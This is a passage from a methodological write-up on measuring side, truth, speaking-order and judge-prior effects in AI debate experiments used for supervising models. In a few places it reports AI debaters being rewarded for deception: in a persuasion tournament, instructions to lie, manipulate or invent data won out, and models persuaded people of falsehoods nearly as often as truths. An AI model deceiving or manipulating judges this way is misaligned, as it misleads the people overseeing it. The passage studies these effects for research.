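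The combined model predicted the winner 73.7% of the time. A model that used only linguistic features, such as questions, numbers and emotional words, did so 66.1% of the time, or in about nine fewer debates. Audience applause and laughter predicted the winner only 58.5% of the time. Because the combined model learned what counted as strong from debates with known winners, its labels are only indirect evidence that some arguments are better. Ratings by people who didn't know the results are more convincing. They rated 44.4% of the winning sides' topics as strong, against 30.1% of the losing sides'.

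An analyst can do the same for an AI debate by having a model list each side's main arguments from the transcripts and rewrite them at equal length in the same plain style. Raters then score each argument separately without seeing which side won. Human raters are preferable because other models may share the judge's prior in favour of one side and score that side's arguments higher.

To test the effect of style, the analyst can keep the arguments and change how one side expresses them. Liu and colleagues did this by giving their debaters a content plan, which set out the points and evidence for each speech, and a separate style plan. To make a jargon-heavy version, they kept the content plan and rewrote only one side's later speeches. If plain rewrites removed the proposition's advantage on the smartphone motion, the advantage would have come from how its debaters write about bans. If the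 advantage remained, the points themselves would be more likely to be the cause.

### Why the opposition won 71.7% of one set of debates

Prasad and Nguyen's judged debates are a good case for these tests because several causes could explain the results. Ten models debated six policy motions, and six AI judges read each transcript. The opposition won 43 of the 60 debates. If each debate were an independent fair coin toss, a split this uneven would occur about 0.1% of the time.

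Speaking order is an unlikely cause, because all three rounds were simultaneous and the opposition had no extra chance to reply. But the judges' prompt printed the proposition's speech first and the opposition's last in every round. Judges such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can favour the side that speaks last, and this experiment did not reverse the order to check for that bias. Doing so now would take 360 new verdicts, six for each debate, but no new speeches.

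Differences in skill probably don't explain the overall result, since the schedule balanced the sides and almost every model took part in 12 debates. But they could easily distort the results for a single motion, because no two models debated the same motion again with sides swapped, and each motion had only ten debates. Even if both sides were equally likely to win each debate, one or the other would win at least seven of ten about a third of the time. The results can support a claim about these six motions together, but not about which of them were lopsided.

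The opposition's advantage held across topics, which suggests a cause that the motions share. Layout is one candidate. The judging criteria are another, because judges had to track unanswered arguments and look for direct quotations of the opponent, both of which could help a side whose main job is to attack. A general preference for the status quo would also favour the opposition if most of the motions called for change. The negated motions would help distinguish this preference from a layout effect, since the preference would then favour the proposition while a layout effect would still favour the opposition. Prasad and Nguyen had given both sides explicit burdens of proof to make the motions fair, so an obvious imbalance in wording is less likely, though still possible.

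The judges were unanimous in 38.3% of debates, far more often than if they had voted independently. If each judge had voted for the opposition 71.7% of the time regardless of the others, about 14% of the verdicts would have been unanimous. The judges must have been responding to something in common, which could be the quality of the speeches, a shared prior or the order on the page. Counting each judge's votes on each motion would narrow this down. One or two judges nearly always choosing the opposition would suggest a problem with those judges, while similar rates for all six would suggest a problem with the speeches or the prompt.

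Prasad and Nguyen also ran 180 debates in which models faced copies of themselves, 30 on each motion, but didn't have them judged. Judging these transcripts would give a better estimate of each motion's side advantage, because there is no skill gap between the debaters. Having each transcript read in both orders would also measure the layout effect. The interval for a single motion would still be wide, about 18 points in either direction.

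### Why one judge kept choosing the same stance

In the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, repeatedly chose the same stance in both sequential and simultaneous debates. It also did so in consultancy, where one model argues for a single stance and the judge asks it questions. Chance inflates the figures more when there are fewer verdicts.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the more popular stance | Average from coin tosses |
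|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

The 24 verdicts on simultaneous debates came from 12 debates, each read in two orders. If the two readings always agreed, coin tosses would give 61% instead of 58%, still far below the observed figure.

Carro and colleagues attribute the advantage to the judge's prior, but one stance may instead have been easier to defend. They had expected this for some questions, particularly scenarios with little moral ambiguity, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have or whether a judge should accept a bribe. Any competent debate judge would probably side against the bribe most of the time, even if it started with an open mind.

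The consultancy results give some support to the explanation based on priors. Consultants argued equally often for each stance, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have split its eight verdicts 4–4. On average, about 6.2 went to one stance. Even if the judge chose that stance in all four sessions where the consultant argued for it, it must have chosen it in about 2.2 of the four where the consultant argued against it. The judge apparently resisted a case that nobody had rebutted. But a case for taking a bribe can fail without an opponent, so this doesn't rule out the other explanation.

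Ratings of the arguments also suggest that their quality did not decide the debates. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that a model had made for and against its own beliefs, and rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Yet the models won more often when they argued for what they believed. The comparison used single arguments and a different judge, so the two results may not conflict as much as they seem to.

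The debaters' advantage when arguing for their beliefs may come partly from the judge's prior. The models and the judge probably agreed about most of the easier scenarios. A model that argued for honesty would then have been defending its own belief, the judge's likely belief and the easier position at once. The researchers made this overlap more likely by keeping only the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models gave stable answers. This removed many of the questions on which a model might have been undecided. The 84.5% figure is therefore probably higher than a random set of motions would produce.

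A prior can't be the whole explanation, since no question in the simultaneous debates had all 24 verdicts on one side. The results of Radharapu and colleagues suggest that easy questions aren't either. They tested five models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, on moral dilemmas where no more than 70% of people had given the same answer. When judging debates on these dilemmas, the models declared ties less often than they gave neutral answers when asked directly. This shows that the models readily take sides on hard questions, but not that a judge always takes the same side.

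Both causes probably contributed, and the published results can't show which was larger because the researchers never measured the judge's prior. Three further checks would help, and none needs a new debate:

- **No-debate verdicts:** Claude 3.5 Haiku would answer all 145 questions without a transcript. If its answers often differed from the stance it later favoured, the prior would be a poor explanation.
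- **A second judge:** A model with different no-debate answers would read the same transcripts. If it favoured the other stance on the questions where the two priors differed, the prior would be the main cause on those questions.
- **Ambiguous questions only:** One of the source datasets already marks its scenarios as high or low in ambiguity. If the 84.5% fell close to 60% on the ambiguous ones, most of the consistency would come from questions with an easy side.

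## Separating side advantage from truth advantage when a motion has a correct answer

Some motions are true or false, such as "Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun", which is true. If the proposition won 80% of debates on this motion between equally skilled models, the tests described so far would flag it as lopsided. But people who use debate to supervise AI want this result, because the judge may not know the answer and the debate helps only if the debater who is right wins more often.

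Truth advantage is how much more likely a debater is to win because they were assigned the correct position. Like side advantage, it is easiest to handle in log-odds. If nothing else favours either side, a truth advantage of 0.9 means that the correct side wins 71% of debates, and a truth advantage of zero means that it wins 50%.

### Debating both versions of a claim

A record on one motion can't show how much of the 80% is due to truth. On a true motion, the proposition's log-odds of winning are the side advantage plus the truth advantage, and 80% is 1.39 in log-odds. That total could be all side advantage or all truth advantage. It could also be a side advantage of 2 and a truth advantage of −0.61, which would mean the judge prefers wrong answers. Swapping the debaters doesn't help, because whoever defends a true motion also defends the correct answer.

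The remedy is to debate the false version as well: "Venus takes less time to rotate once than to orbit the Sun". The proposition is now wrong, so the truth advantage counts against it. Suppose it wins 40% of these debates:

true version: side + truth = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

false version: side − truth = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

The average of the two figures is the side advantage, 0.49, which here means the part that stays with the proposition in both versions. Half the difference between them is the truth advantage, 0.90. This calculation is the negation test from the previous section, applied to a claim whose answer is known.

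Once the analyst has both numbers, it is possible to correct one and keep the other:

| Correction | Proposition wins, true version | Proposition wins, false version | Correct side wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Remove the side advantage only | 71% | 29% | 71% |
| Balance each version to 50:50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Balancing the two sides within each version would necessarily make the judge useless. Removing only the side advantage barely changes the overall figure in this example, but it makes the two error rates equal. Before the correction, the judge accepts 40% of false claims and rejects 20% of true ones. Afterwards, both rates are 29%. A larger side advantage would lower the overall figure more. With a side advantage of 2 and the same truth advantage, the correct side would win 95% of debates on the true version but only 25% on the false one, or 60% overall.

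With 100 independent debates on each version, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.16, so the 95% interval for the truth advantage runs from 0.58 to 1.21. If the debaters differ in skill, the analyst should run swapped pairs on each version and compute the two log-odds with the skill-free formula. In a full regression, both versions of a claim have the same motion number, and a separate column codes truth as 1 for true motions and −1 for false ones.

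### When rewording changes the contest

The calculation assumes that rewording the motion leaves the side advantage unchanged. The Venus pair probably comes close to meeting this assumption, because each side has to defend a comparison in both versions. The pair "This drug can cause hearing loss" and "This drug cannot cause hearing loss" fits it much less well. One well-documented case may be enough to establish the first claim, while a debater defending the second has to rule out every case.

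Suppose the side advantage is 0.4 higher on the "can" version than on the "cannot" version. If the drug does cause hearing loss, the estimated truth advantage will be 0.2 too high. If it doesn't, the estimate will be 0.2 too low. A single pair of motions can't reveal this error, because two win rates can't determine three unknowns.

An analyst can separate the truth advantage from the effect of wording by using several pairs of motions, each with a "can" and a "cannot" version of the same claim. The analyst picks claims so that the "can" version is true in half of the pairs and the "cannot" version is true in the other half. If the estimated truth advantage averages 1.0 in the first half and 0.6 in the second, the actual truth advantage is about 0.8, and the 0.4 difference comes from the wording. This works if the claims in the two halves are otherwise alike.

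In any one pair, the truth advantage includes everything else that helps or hurts the true position. The judge may already know the answer, or may believe a popular myth that puts the correct side at a disadvantage. With pairs covering many claims, some of these leanings cancel out, but the effect of knowledge doesn't, because judges who know something usually lean towards the truth. Verdicts given without a debate show how much of the advantage existed before the debate.

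For a fixed budget, it is therefore better to debate many claims a few times than one claim many times. Suppose the truth advantage varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the analyst can afford 200 debates:

| Pairs of motions | Debates per pair | Standard error of the average truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.19 |

These figures are approximate. With only two debates on each version, many of the separate log-odds would be infinite, so the analyst would have to estimate the average in a single regression. Fifty pairs would give a good estimate of the average truth advantage but almost no information about any particular claim.

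### Matches that cross truth with speaking order

Many experiments have no proposition or opposition. Each debater defends one of two rival answers, so the effects to separate are truth, skill and speaking order. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran a tournament that has the right design for this. Their debaters were copies of one model with different instructions on how to persuade, and they argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. Every match had four debates. With g for A's lead in skill, t for the truth advantage and f for the advantage of speaking first, A's log-odds in each are:

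| Answer A defends | A speaks | A's log-odds of winning | Illustrative win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | First | g + t + f | 85% |
| Correct | Second | g + t − f | 75% |
| Incorrect | First | g − t + f | 55% |
| Incorrect | Second | g − t − f | 40% |

To rank the instructions, Reedi and colleagues combined the judge's log-probabilities from all four debates and declared the debater with the higher total the winner, which cancels the effects of truth and order. The same four results can also be used to measure those effects. In the illustration, the average log-odds give a skill gap of 0.66. Comparing the first two rows with the last two gives a truth advantage of 0.76, and comparing the debates A opened with those it didn't gives an order effect of 0.31.

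The size of a truth advantage depends on the wrong answer as well as the right one. The stories came with four answers to each question, and Reedi and colleagues used the wrong answer listed right after the correct one. Liu and colleagues made their detective debates harder by accusing the innocent suspect whom readers of the original stories most suspected. The same debaters and judge would probably show a smaller truth advantage when the wrong answer is more tempting, so figures from different studies aren't directly comparable.

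Better debaters may increase the truth advantage. In one run of the tournament, instructions with higher ratings for persuasion also led the judge to more correct answers on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. But the run included a family of deliberately bad instructions, which probably inflates the correlation. Selecting for persuasion can also reward deception. In an example run, the family that told debaters to lie, manipulate or invent data overtook the family based on logic and evidence in the last two of 20 rounds.

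### Telling trust apart from discernment

A judge can look accurate without being able to recognise a correct answer. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer solves a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. One proposer, Qwen3.5-122B, could solve 74% of the coding problems, so a judge who approved all its solutions would be right about 74% of the time with no truth advantage. The researchers therefore used a score that gives equal weight to verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions.

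They also report how the critic's opening statement changed the judge's approval rates for correct and incorrect solutions separately. Both rates move together if the critic only makes the judge more or less trusting, but approval of correct solutions rises relative to incorrect ones if the critic helps the judge tell them apart. The last two columns are half the sum and half the difference of the published shifts, all in percentage points.

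| Debater / judge | Approval of correct solutions | Approval of incorrect solutions | Change in trust | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | −16.6 | +18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | −4.1 | +16.4 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +20.9 | +12.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | +2.7 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +2.0 |

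The critic made the first judge much less likely to side with the proposer and Opus 4.5 much more likely to, but both became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The proposer's win rate alone would have shown only the opposite shifts. The last two pairings changed very little in either respect.

This only approximates the negated-motion test because the correct and incorrect solutions answer different problems, and the proposer probably got the harder ones wrong. Comparing the same solutions with and without a critic partly controls for that difference, but a critic could still be more useful on one kind of problem than the other.

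### Truth against what the judge already believes

In 2026, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known science and technology and showed every debate in both orders. They also gave half their model judges a correct general belief about the topic and the other half an incorrect one. The same arithmetic used for negated motions applies here, with the judge's belief in place of the motion's wording.

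When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, instances given the correct belief chose the true statement 91.4% of the time before the debate and 93.4% afterwards. Instances given the incorrect belief went from 13.1% to 8.1%. Assuming the two beliefs were equally strong, the truth advantage fell from 0.24 to 0.11, while the effect of the belief rose from 2.13 to 2.54. The small drop in truth advantage could easily be chance, but the debates clearly did not overcome the assigned beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, though its accuracy when given the incorrect belief rose from 3.5% to only 20.2%.

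Truth can even be a disadvantage. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven judges discuss each debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of the same model, minority judges who had the correct answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who had the incorrect answer switched to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, where minority judges gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time and switched to it 27.8% of the time.

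People's existing beliefs matter in a similar way when only one side speaks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) combined four experiments in which language models tried to persuade people. The models' persuasion rate was 81% when they argued for the truth and 78% when they argued against it, a difference that could be chance (p = .333). In log-odds, that is an advantage of 1.36 for the persuader and 0.09 for the truth. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found a related weakness in GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B, which judged more accurately after hearing a lone adviser who was right but much less accurately after hearing one who was wrong.

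In the persuasion experiments, the truth advantage varied widely with people's initial confidence in their answer. It was only about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the measure, for those who began 50% confident, and 14 to 17 points for those who began 90% confident. Much of the advantage seems to come from people who already know the answer and won't change it, which is little help to a supervisor who doesn't know it.

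Models defending false answers also conceded far more often, and those that conceded usually failed. So some of the truth advantage may come from a model's reluctance to defend a falsehood, and a debater trained only to win could lose that reluctance. Analysts should report the truth advantage with and without the debates in which someone concedes. If the advantage disappears when those debates are excluded, the judge hasn't shown much ability to spot a bad argument.

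### How large the truth advantage has been

When each debate sets a correct answer against an incorrect one and the design balances everything else, the truth advantage can be calculated directly from the judge's accuracy. The log-odds below use published accuracy figures.

| Study and judges | Correct side wins | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 88% | 2.0 |
| Khan and colleagues, models | 76% | 1.2 |
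| Carro and colleagues (2026), people | 58% | 0.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, people | 52% | 0.1 |

The judges in the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues couldn't read the story themselves, which probably explains much of the large advantage. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, looked at weak judges who could see the same material as the debaters, and Elasky and colleagues describe its gains from debate as weak or absent. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so they are more useful for their designs than as estimates for current systems.

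Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited many people who started with the wrong belief. Only 41% chose the true statement before the debate, so the 58% who chose it afterwards understates the debate's effect. The debate moved them towards the truth by 0.66 in log-odds. The last row of the table needs more caution because order and truth are hard to separate in that study.

### Four detective stories and one speaking order each

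In the detective-story study, each judge read one debate in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In debates without deliberate rhetorical tricks, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that speaking first is a substantial advantage and say their design estimates this effect without confounding.

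The design balances speaking order against truth across the four stories, but each story had only one speaking order. If the two stories in which the culprit's side spoke first were also easier to judge, that difference in difficulty would produce the same result.

| Story | Culprit's side spoke | People right | Models right, no tricks | Readers choosing the culprit over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
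| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 3 of 6 | 84% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 2 of 6 | 53% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 | 58% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 | 86% |

The figures for people cover the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last column shows the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes cast for the two suspects in the debate. These votes come from a website where readers of the full stories vote on each suspect.

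The gap between 63% and 41% is 0.90 in log-odds. If the stories were equally hard, speaking first would add 0.45 and speaking second would subtract 0.45. If order had no effect, the two sets of stories would have to differ in difficulty by 0.90. That is plausible, because the *Briefcase* and *Leprechaun* stories differ by 0.94 even though they had the same speaking order.

The published p-value, below .001, is calculated as if the 369 judges were independent tests of speaking order, but there are only four stories. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that the two easiest stories both had the culprit's side first. A t-test on the four story averages gives a p-value of about .13.

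The larger gap in the debates without tricks, 75% to 32%, comes from 72 people who read just four transcripts, one per story, so it is not separate evidence. In the other debates, which used 64 transcripts, the gap was only about 60% to 43%.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges chose the side that used a rhetorical trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This result has the same weakness. The first speaker in each story always accused the same suspect, so a stronger case against that suspect would look like an advantage for speaking first.

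Some indirect evidence suggests that the stories aren't the whole explanation. Website readers found the culprit slightly more easily in the stories where the culprit's side spoke second, with an average of 72% of votes going to the culprit, compared with 68% in the others. The six model judges also did better on those stories, getting 8 of 12 verdicts right, compared with 5 of 12 on the others. In the *Leprechaun* story, 86% of the readers' votes went to the culprit, but only 51% of the debate judges chose him, as we would expect if speaking second were a disadvantage.

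But the readers saw whole stories, while the judges saw only what the debaters chose to mention. The model judges may also favor one speaking position, perhaps the last. And the explanations suggest that the evidence mattered a lot. In the *Necklace* story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence, chiefly the marks left by the culprit's heels, were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. One judge of the *Briefcase* debates complained that "there isn't enough evidence to link either porter to the crime". Speaking first probably helped, but we can't tell from the study how much.

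Liu and colleagues could settle this by reversing the order of the speakers within each stage and showing the same text to new judges. No new speeches would be needed, because the debaters wrote their opening accounts and main arguments independently, and their rebuttals answered a fixed summary of the opponent's case. If the true gap is 22 points, a test with about 80 judges for each order, spread evenly over the four stories, would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The two orders would be compared within each story, so differences in difficulty between stories would no longer affect the result.

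Until then, the truth advantage from this study is also uncertain. Averaging the two orders gives 0.08, which is close to zero, but four stories are far too few to estimate the advantage in general. Choosing the most suspicious innocent person as the rival would also lower the figure.

### When nobody agrees on the answer

The motion "Schools should ban smartphones" has no reference answer. If the side in favour of a ban keeps winning after the analyst has changed the judges, the debaters and the speaking order, it may have the better case. Whether that counts as a bias depends partly on what the debates are for.

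The case for balancing a motion even if one side has the better arguments is strongest when the aim is to rank debaters. The merits of a smartphone ban have no bearing on which model debates better, and a strong case on one side makes as many debates uninformative as a prejudiced judge does. There is also no independent check on which case is better. Astronomers can measure how long Venus takes to rotate, but for a smartphone ban the analyst has only the verdicts, and treating the usual winner as right would mistake any bias the judges share for a fact about the motion. Watching whether the advantage grows during the debate doesn't solve this, because debates can also strengthen false beliefs, as they did when Claude Sonnet 4 read debates about them.

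Carro and colleagues (2025) found that models had an advantage when arguing for their own beliefs, and took this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also suggested telling human judges about the pattern. But a model that argues against its own view of a moral dilemma isn't necessarily defending anything false. If most models share a view, judges who learn to reward conviction will mostly reward that view.

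The argument against balancing is that preferring balanced motions can mean preferring the ones that judges can't assess. A judge who picks at random makes every motion look perfectly balanced, while a careful one will find that some cases are weak. Balancing also excludes many questions on which people would want supervision. For example, a debate about whether a judge should accept a bribe ought to end the same way nearly every time. If a training scheme adjusted the rewards so that both sides did equally well, the model would get no signal that one position was worse.

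Debating the negated motion as well resolves part of the disagreement. An advantage that stays with the proposition in both versions has nothing to do with smartphones, so there is no reason to keep it for either purpose. Any remaining advantage comes from the position being defended. It makes sense to balance that too when ranking models, but for supervision it is safer to leave it in and find out how far the judge can be trusted.

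Motions with known answers can help show how much evidence a judge's verdict provides on a policy motion. If a judge has a truth advantage of 0.9 on motions with known answers and no other leaning, one verdict should move an undecided person to 71% confidence in the winning side. If its truth advantage is close to zero, its consistent verdicts for a smartphone ban are hardly evidence for the ban. However, skill on factual motions may not carry over to policy, because a judge that is good at recognising true claims about planets may not be similarly good at judging claims about what schools should do.

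## Screening, filtering and reweighting motions

Analysts can screen for lopsided motions before any debate by asking people which motions look contestable. They can also wait until after the debates, then drop the motions that turned out lopsided or give them less weight. Collecting ratings takes far fewer resources than running debates, so many researchers start with ratings, and some use only ratings.

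### Screening by ratings

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, describe their topic screening in enough detail to copy. They collected 60 candidate propositions from debate websites and practice lists for short online debates in which people argued with GPT-4 or with each other. They required that every participant could understand the topic and quickly think of reasons for both sides, that the topic was broad enough for people to choose their own angle, and that opinions on it were reasonably divided.

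Twenty crowd workers in the United States then rated each proposition from 1 to 5 on three scales: whether they agreed with it, how much they knew about it and how easy it would be to debate. Salvi and colleagues turned the ratings into four scores:

- **Strength:** the average distance of the agreement ratings from 3, the neutral point.
- **Unanimousness:** the number of raters who agreed minus the number who disagreed, ignoring the sign.
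- **Knowledge:** the average knowledge rating.
- **Debatableness:** the average rating for ease of debate.

If 12 raters agreed with a proposition, five disagreed and three were neutral, its unanimousness would be 7. The researchers removed the ten most unanimous propositions and then the 20 least debatable of the rest. They sorted the remaining 30 by strength into three groups of ten. Keeping the penny in circulation was in the weakest group, animal research in the middle one and school uniforms in the strongest.

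This procedure removes a fixed number of topics regardless of the pool's quality. With only 20 raters, a balanced topic can also look lopsided by chance. If the public were evenly divided on a topic and nobody was neutral, the raters would still split 14–6 or worse about 12% of the time.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, used five stages to choose 50 topics for debates between people and a chatbot:

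1. They gathered candidates from debate archives, Model UN lists, Reddit, Quora and newspaper opinion pages.
2. They removed topics that were too technical, outdated, one-sided or purely factual.
3. They scored the rest from 0 to 5 for relevance to everyday life. Using AI to grade student essays scored 5, and admitting Ukraine to NATO scored 2.
4. They rewrote the shortlist as concrete scenarios. "Should public transport be free?" became a question about a city that plans to pay for free transport by raising parking fees.
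5. They reviewed the set for variety and adjusted the wording when one stance seemed much stronger.

None of the five stages includes a trial debate, so nobody knows whether the adjustments made the topics more balanced. The transport scenario may even have made its topic less balanced, because it gives opponents a specific cost to attack.

A third group, in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, had two expert debaters rate 52 motions for how polarised they were, and kept 13 of the less polarised ones. This is close to the opposite of what Salvi and colleagues wanted. A motion that splits the public into two hostile halves has a unanimousness of about zero, so it would pass Salvi and colleagues' first filter but probably fail the experts' screen. Both screens are reasonable, but neither measures which side would win.

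### What ratings can and can't predict

Unanimousness helps predict the judge's prior if the judges resemble the raters. American crowd workers' views may not predict a language model's leanings well. For a model judge, asking for a verdict without showing it a debate transcript is a more direct way to predict its prior, and it costs less.

Ratings can also predict whether people will change their minds. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, each extra point in a topic's average knowledge rating was associated with 73% lower odds that a participant's opinion would move in either direction. Debatableness seemed to have the opposite association, with 118% higher odds per point, but the interval ranged from 12% lower to 473% higher. Rated strength correlated very poorly with the strength of opinion that participants reported, and the three groups of topics hardly differed in how often people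 changed their minds.

None of these scores measures which side is easier to argue. Debatableness is one number for the whole topic, so a motion could score well because it is very easy to attack and only moderately easy to defend. It would be better to ask respondents how easy each side is to argue and take the difference. The result would still be a forecast by people who had not seen the debate, like the vetoes at human tournaments.

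Only running debates can reveal the combined effect of the arguments, the debaters' abilities, the speaking order and the judge. The motions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* were carefully worded, but the opposition still won 71.7% of the judged debates. The two human studies collected too little data per topic to check afterwards whether their motions were balanced. Salvi and colleagues ran five debates per topic in most conditions, and Jiang and colleagues had about five participants per topic in total.

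It therefore makes sense to use ratings to remove obvious failures, such as motions that hardly anyone understands, and to judge balance from an initial set of real debates.

### Three treatments of the same ten motions

Suppose debaters A and B have argued ten motions, with 20 swapped pairs on each, for a total of 400 debates. A is better by 0.5 in log-odds. The motions have five sizes of side advantage, and at each size one motion favours the proposition and one favours the opposition. All figures in this example are illustrative calculations that assume independent debates.

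| Side advantages | Proposition's chance between equals | A's average win rate | Information per debate | Share of all information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.1 | 52% and 48% | 62% | 0.235 | 29% |
| 0.3 and −0.3 | 57% and 43% | 62% | 0.231 | 28% |
| 1 and −1 | 73% and 27% | 60% | 0.192 | 24% |
| 2 and −2 | 88% and 12% | 55% | 0.110 | 13% |
| 3 and −3 | 95% and 5% | 52% | 0.049 | 6% |

Information here is A's chance of winning times its chance of losing, averaged over the two sides. The standard error of a skill estimate is one divided by the square root of the summed information, a standard rule given in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026).

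An analyst who wants to know how much better A is has three main options:

- **Drop:** remove every motion on which the proposition's chance between equals lies outside 40–60%. This leaves four motions.
- **Weight:** keep all ten, but average A's win rates using the information per debate as weights. A motion with side advantage 3 then counts about a fifth as much as a nearly balanced one.
- **Model:** keep all ten and fit a Bradley–Terry model with a term for each motion's side advantage.

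| Treatment | Debates used | Estimated skill gap | Standard error | Gap divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0.34 | 0.083 | 4.0 |
| Drop six motions | 160 | 0.49 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Weight win rates | 400 | 0.41 | 0.105 | 3.9 |
| Model side advantage | 400 | 0.50 | 0.126 | 4.0 |
| Drop six motions, then spend all 400 debates on the other four | 400 | 0.49 | 0.102 | 4.8 |

Without any correction, the estimate is a third too small. Medical statisticians call this problem non-collapsibility. An effect on the log-odds that is the same in every group looks smaller when the groups are pooled. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives an example in which a treatment lowers the log-odds of lung disease by 0.5 for both smokers and non-smokers. In a study with equal numbers of each, the pooled effect is only 0.425. The shrinkage grows as the groups' starting risks move apart. *Conditional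 average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows this with an effect of 1 that falls to 0.79. In debate, lopsided motions correspond to groups with very different starting risks.

Dropping the six motions nearly removes the shrinkage but almost doubles the standard error, because those motions held 43% of the information. More than half of that information came from the two motions with side advantages of 1 and −1. These motions are clearly lopsided, but each debate on them still provides about four-fifths as much information as a debate on a balanced motion.

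Weighting the win rates reduces the influence of lopsided motions, but the win rates still understate the skill gap. The analyst can avoid this by first estimating the gap separately for each motion, as the average of A's log-odds of winning as proposition and as opposition. Averaging these estimates with weights equal to one over their squared standard errors gives 0.50 with a standard error of 0.126, the same as the model. With only a few debates per motion, though, some of the separate log-odds would be infinite, so the model is the safer choice. The model itself does not need information weights. It already gives lopsided motions little influence, and discounting them twice would raise the standard error to about 0.132.

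The model gives a larger standard error than the uncorrected analysis, but it also gives a larger estimate of the gap. In this example, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error is 4.0 with or without the model, so the larger standard error is not a reason to avoid the model. Software that ignored motions and sides would give the uncorrected estimate a standard error of 0.101 and a ratio of 3.3, so the model clearly improves on that analysis. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) reports that larger standard errors after adjustment discouraged researchers from adjusting logistic models for years, although adjustment can make a real effect easier to detect.

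An analyst who only wants to know whether A is better than B can use the raw swapped results. The correction matters when the analyst also wants to know how much better, or when different debaters have argued different motions.

Modelling side advantage is the natural choice for debates that have already taken place, because it doesn't require discarding any of them. Fang and colleagues classify home advantage as a feature of the comparison, not the competitor, and explain that such terms let a model separate merit from circumstance.

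Dropping motions becomes more attractive before the main contest. In the last row of the table, the analyst knows which four motions are balanced and spends the whole budget on them, which gives the clearest result in the table. The table leaves out the work of finding those four, so screening is worthwhile only if many later contests will use the set. For ordinary benchmarks, Balkır and colleagues describe a method that picks the most informative test items for each model and needs 2% of the usual budget, but this saving makes up for the initial work of measuring the items only after about 70 model evaluations.

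### When the weights are wrong

The information a motion provides also depends on who is debating, which a single list of weights for all pairings does not account for. Suppose A is better than B by 2. On a balanced motion, A wins 88% of the time and the information per debate is 0.105. If A argues the hard side of a motion with side advantage 2, A wins 50% of the time and the information per debate is 0.25. A lopsided motion can thus serve as a handicap for the stronger debater, provided that other debates have already established the motion's side advantage.

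Ignoring uncertainty in the estimates can also change which items are selected. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compares two ways to rank benchmark items by information, one that takes the estimated difficulties at face value and one that averages over their uncertainty. The rank correlation between them was 0.28 for fairly weak models and −0.40 for fairly strong ones, so they would often choose different items. Side-advantage estimates for motions with only a few debates are at least as uncertain, so an analyst should shrink them before calculating weights.

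### Why opposite motions don't cancel out

Across the ten motions, the proposition wins exactly half of the debates on average, but six of the motions are lopsided.

Pairing motions with opposite side advantages can cancel the advantages, but it doesn't recover the information lost on each motion. A win probability of 88% and one of 12% both give information of 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. Pairing a motion with a side advantage of 2 with one at −2 gives an average of 0.11 per debate, compared with 0.235 on a balanced motion, so the analyst needs about 2.1 times as many debates for the same precision. With motions at 3 and −3, the analyst needs 4.8 times as many.

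Better motions of the same kind wouldn't help much either. In the test theory behind *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, some questions separate strong and weak models more sharply than others, but this matters little when a question is far too easy or too hard for the models being tested.

Matching is useful when debaters can't swap sides. If A argued only in favor of the motion with a side advantage of 2, it would win 92% of the time. If it also argued in favor of the motion at −2, its average win rate would be 55%, the same as if it had argued both sides of either motion. Unlike swapping, however, matching works only if the analyst has estimated both side advantages correctly.

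### What filtering costs

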